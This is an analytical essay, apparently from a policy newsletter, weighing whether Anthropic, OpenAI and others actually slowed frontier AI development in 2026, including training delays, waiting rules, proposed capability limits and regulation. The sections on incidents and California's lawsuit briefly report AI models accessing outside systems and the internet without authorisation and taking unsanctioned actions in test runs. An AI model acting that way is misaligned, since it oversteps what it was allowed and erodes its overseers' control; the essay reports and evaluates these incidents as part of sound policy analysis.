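The November findings also show that Anthropic was still training new models at about the time its chief executive called for a slower pace. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the company finished training three unreleased models between July and October, the last in September or October.

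### Six weeks and fourteen days

In his second essay, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. He said the company would use the time to improve security and alignment, and would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January. He also said no security incident had prompted the decision.

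Outsiders cannot see when a company starts pretraining, so they mostly have to take Anthropic's word for the delay. But Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile article on a partisan site, says Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus in late October that the company had postponed pretraining a frontier model by more than a month. Investors can sue over false statements in an American prospectus, so such a disclosure would be better evidence of a real delay than an essay. It would also mean that Anthropic had decided on most of the delay at least a month before Amodei presented it as a step towards pacing the frontier.

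The prospectus described the delay as protection against theft of the model's weights, and Amodei also cited alignment as a reason. One critic quoted by Freedom Bunker suspected that Anthropic had missed its schedule and then presented the delay as restraint. Project plans from before September would show whether the model would have been ready for training in November. METR's embedded team might be able to see them.

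Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% to $106.45 on the day of the essay, WPXI reported, so investors do not seem to have minded. The rise does not show that they expected the delay to be harmless, because they could already have read about most of it in the prospectus, and other news may have moved the price.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay looks smaller beside METR's estimate. At double speed, a year produces 104 weeks of progress at the old pace. If the delay stopped all progress for six weeks, Anthropic would still make 92 weeks' worth (46 × 2), or 77% more than it used to make in a year. The actual loss would be smaller, because staff can keep improving other models and methods while pretraining is delayed.

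Amodei also announced an experimental waiting rule. After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it in research to make future models more capable. The rule is meant to limit recursive self-improvement, in which each AI model helps to build a better one. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*.

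The better the new model is, the more such a rule slows research, because researchers keep using the old model while they wait. If the new model would make research 10% faster, researchers who wait 14 days lose 1.4 days of work at the old pace (14 × 0.1).

| Speedup from the new model | Lost in a 14-day wait | Lost in a 60-day wait | Lost in a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.4 days | 6 days | 9 days |
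| 50% | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |
| 100% | 14 days | 60 days | 90 days |

A wait therefore slows progress least when each model is only slightly better than the last, and most when a model is about to make research much faster. That is sensible for a speed limit, but a 14-day wait would still allow up to 26 generations of models in a year if training took no time, compared with four for a 90-day wait.

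An outsider could not easily tell if Anthropic broke the rule, because the company decides which models advance the frontier and exempts safety research, which can overlap with capabilities research. METR's team could check when staff began using a new model for each purpose, if its access includes those records.

Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until it is better at detecting misuse. People can see that no new models are being released, but they can't yet distinguish the pause from the usual gap between releases. The company released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, 48 days after Claude Opus 5.5, so the pause would have to last beyond late December to exceed that gap. A pause in releases does little to slow research, because Anthropic can use an unreleased model internally. METR's estimate of the speedup depended partly on unreleased models. An earlier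 company estimate that left out the newest of these models was 1.7 times rather than 1.9.

### Whether the other companies slowed

Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, backed the call for a slowdown, according to The Indian Express. Google then released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Models are trained before they are released, so these releases do not rule out a slowdown inside the company. But reports on the November essays mention delays only at Anthropic and OpenAI.

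Mark Zuckerberg opposed coordination and told companies to police themselves without anyone's permission or "a cartel". But in September he said Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, ETV Bharat reported. If so, Meta slowed at least one release while rejecting the campaign. PYMNTS's August headline, *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*, suggests a simpler contrast than the later record supports.

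Anthropic and OpenAI also kept releasing models. Ten days after the September essay, Anthropic released Opus 5.5, and OpenAI announced GPT-6 Sol minutes later. An Anthropic product manager told CNBC in November that the company had "called for pacing, not pausing". That is consistent with the essay, but the call is hard to test because nobody has said what pace would be slow enough.

### OpenAI's proposal for limits

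Hours after Amodei's second essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed in *People must remain in control of the future* that developers agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence. The limits would rise as safety methods and human abilities improved, and a developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing each one. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future.

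OpenAI suggested using perplexity and other tests to set the limits. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word). A perplexity of 2 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. OpenAI published the logarithm of perplexity, about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, according to Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026). If these are natural logarithms, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.5. Pachocki thinks new abilities may appear when the logarithm is between 0.68 and 0.70, a perplexity of about 2, but he does not know which ones.

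One advantage of perplexity over tests of dangerous abilities is that a developer can measure it continuously during pretraining. It would still make a poor limit by itself. Companies test on different data, so their figures are not comparable, and OpenAI calculated its own on internal code that outsiders cannot see. A company could also stay within the limit and make its model more capable through later training, which need not change the pretraining figure. Pachocki acknowledges both problems and wants several measures because of them.

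OpenAI's proposal lacks the parts that make a conditional commitment work. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that the proposal does not say where the first limit should lie, who would verify compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules, and that it gives governments no specific role. OpenAI itself complained that it was making safety decisions without knowing whether rivals followed comparable standards. Publishing its perplexity figures is a small first step towards solving this, and Amodei welcomed it. He wants the law to settle the rest, with public agencies or licensed testers able to block a model.

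### Incidents, share sales and politics

The security incidents explain OpenAI's slowdowns better than the statements do, because the company had an immediate reason to stop each time. Its August pause came almost four weeks before Amodei's essay, and Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* links its September pause to a model's unauthorised internet access.

Anthropic's case is less clear, since Amodei denies that any incident prompted the training delay. But much of what he listed in November continued earlier work. Ten days before the first essay, Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had been moving about 150 product engineers to security since April and had blocked most outbound internet traffic from its computing clusters by default. The company also had incidents of its own. Freedom Bunker reports that the prospectus disclosed that four Anthropic models had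 accessed outside systems without authorisation. It also says Britain's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs in late July, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5.

Google's AI division supported the call but has announced no delay like those at OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models caused the summer's best-known incidents. We would expect this if incidents influenced companies more than statements did, but it is weak evidence because it covers so few companies and Google could have slowed without saying so.

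The share sale gave Anthropic reasons to talk about safety. A company about to ask investors for $81 billion benefits from seeming responsible, and METR's finding that the company's research had doubled in speed could also have attracted buyers. These incentives would help explain why Anthropic let METR publish two weeks before trading began, though McCandlish says the work started earlier in the year. The sale explains the second essay less well because Anthropic already had the money by then, although a listed company still has reasons to care about its share price.

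The Accord is a more plausible cause of OpenAI's agreements of 16 November than the lawsuit California filed against the company that week. The Accord came seven weeks earlier, and OpenAI cited it. The lawsuit is an unlikely cause because OpenAI would have needed more than a few days to negotiate with four organisations. Political pressure more broadly could also explain the agreements. ITPro wrote that OpenAI had admitted that political pressure forced its hand, but in the sentence ITPro quotes, OpenAI said only that the assessments "support our commitments" under the Accord.

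If the statements had any effect, it was most likely on the terms of METR's access to Anthropic. The incidents gave the company a reason to invite reviewers, but it could have invited them on the old terms, with unlimited redactions. Because Anthropic had publicly promised access like an employee's, it would have looked bad if it had insisted on a veto. METR's own proposal and the Reuters report on the negotiations, both from the same week as the agreement, made insisting on one more embarrassing. Drafts of the contract from before and after 12 September would show whether the pledge changed the terms.

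### What governments did

President Trump rejected the call in September, saying "whoever wins AI, wins". That same month he announced the Accord with six companies. Amodei writes that the Accord "advocated similar steps" to his proposal for embedded evaluators, but he doesn't claim to have influenced it. His essay could have influenced it, since it raised the idea of outside assessment less than three weeks earlier. But the break-in at Hugging Face had given the White House its own reason to ask for better controls.

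On 25 September, after Trump's meeting with President Xi, the United States and China agreed to further talks and a channel for reporting AI incidents. Amodei had asked for coordination with China in an essay 13 days earlier, and he applauded the steps without taking credit for them. Governments usually prepare such meetings for much longer than 13 days, so the essay could have affected at most the wording of the agreement.

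Congress has changed less. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, writes that states have led AI regulation so far, while politicians in Washington argue over whether federal law should override state laws (preemption). She expects the coming shift in the balance of power there to matter, and reports growing calls for restrictions. These calls come from several sources. In Miotti's account of the bills to ban superintelligence, an engineer's resignation from Anthropic caught lawmakers' attention, and Amodei rejects the halt those bills would impose.

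Congress could also settle some of the factual questions by subpoenaing Anthropic, as the journalist Kelsey Piper suggested and Mowshowitz endorses. A subpoena would let legislators read METR's full report without making the company's secrets public.

California took the strongest action of any state. When he announced the lawsuit, Attorney General Rob Bonta said the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control" at OpenAI. He blamed a culture that put growth ahead of safety. In ITPro's account, he relied on what OpenAI's systems had done, not on any executive's call for a slowdown.

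### The charge of regulatory capture

Within hours of Amodei's second essay, Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, made an accusation of regulatory capture, in which companies shape their regulator's rules in their own interest. He argued that only companies with large legal teams could comply with such rules, so the largest developers would write them and shut out everyone else. He also complained that Amodei wrote at length about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who would have the power to stop it.

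The worry about costs is reasonable. Suppose testing, resident evaluators and legal work cost a developer $50 million a year. That is 0.1% of revenue for a company with $50 billion in sales, and 5% for one with $1 billion. Amodei would answer that the rules apply only to frontier developers, which presumably excludes a company like Argil. A new company trying to reach the frontier would still have to pay.

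Other parts of the plan don't fit the charge well. Amodei wants federal law to be "a floor rather than a ceiling", with states free to go further in most areas, and he opposes any weakening of companies' liability for harm they cause through carelessness. An established company that wanted protection would normally ask for one lenient federal law that overrode the states and shielded it from lawsuits. Mowshowitz, who thinks Anthropic does far too little for safety, agrees with Amodei about both state law and liability.

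The critics also disagree about who would benefit. Le Pogam expects the leading companies to lock out their challengers. The critic who accused Anthropic of disguising a missed schedule thinks that the company has fallen behind and that it wants the law to make its rivals wait. A waiting period for models that advance the frontier would mainly burden the leading company, so a leader trying to keep its position would have little reason to want one. Licensing and mandatory testing could protect a leader better. Congress could reduce that risk by requiring an independent agency, rather than the developers, to choose the testers, and by requiring the government to publish its reasons whenever it blocks a model.

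Amodei has not adequately answered Le Pogam's point about officials. A regulator with the power to block releases could favour a company for political reasons, and the US president calls AI a race to win. Judicial review and fixed deadlines for decisions would limit this power, but both would make the regulator slower to act against a dangerous model.

### "They could just stop"

Some opponents of regulation and some people who fear AI ask why Anthropic doesn't stop building frontier AI. According to Freedom Bunker, David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, argued that someone who really expects such AI might wipe out humanity should not run a company that builds it. Mowshowitz, who is among those who fear AI, writes that the companies could choose to stop.

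Amodei replies that stopping is neither feasible nor desirable. In his view, authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the technology has great benefits, and careful developers can make it safe. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. His position is consistent, because someone can think a technology is dangerous if developed carelessly and still build it. But Anthropic alone would decide when its belief had changed, and Amodei names no test result that would change it, so outsiders cannot check whether the company is keeping its promise to stop.

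The reply also does not explain why Anthropic's own steps are so much smaller than the ones it recommends. If 60 to 90 days is the right wait for everyone, 14 days is presumably too short for Anthropic. Competition is the obvious explanation. Amodei says American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so if only one company waited 90 days, it might lose its lead after one very large advance. A law would avoid this among American companies because all of them would wait, but they could lose some of their lead over Chinese developers, which he says is rarely more than six to twelve months.

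Mowshowitz thinks that even Anthropic's idea of good practice is "woefully inadequate", and that the company's success encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards safety. He cannot show that a stricter Anthropic would have had as much influence. Amodei admits that being ahead speeds up the field, and that a company can set an example without leading, though a less powerful one.

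Anthropic could promise to lengthen its wait from 14 days to 60 once OpenAI and Google adopt the same rule and let METR check it. This would be a larger step, but Anthropic would not take on the whole risk of acting alone. So far Amodei has said only that the number of days may increase over time.
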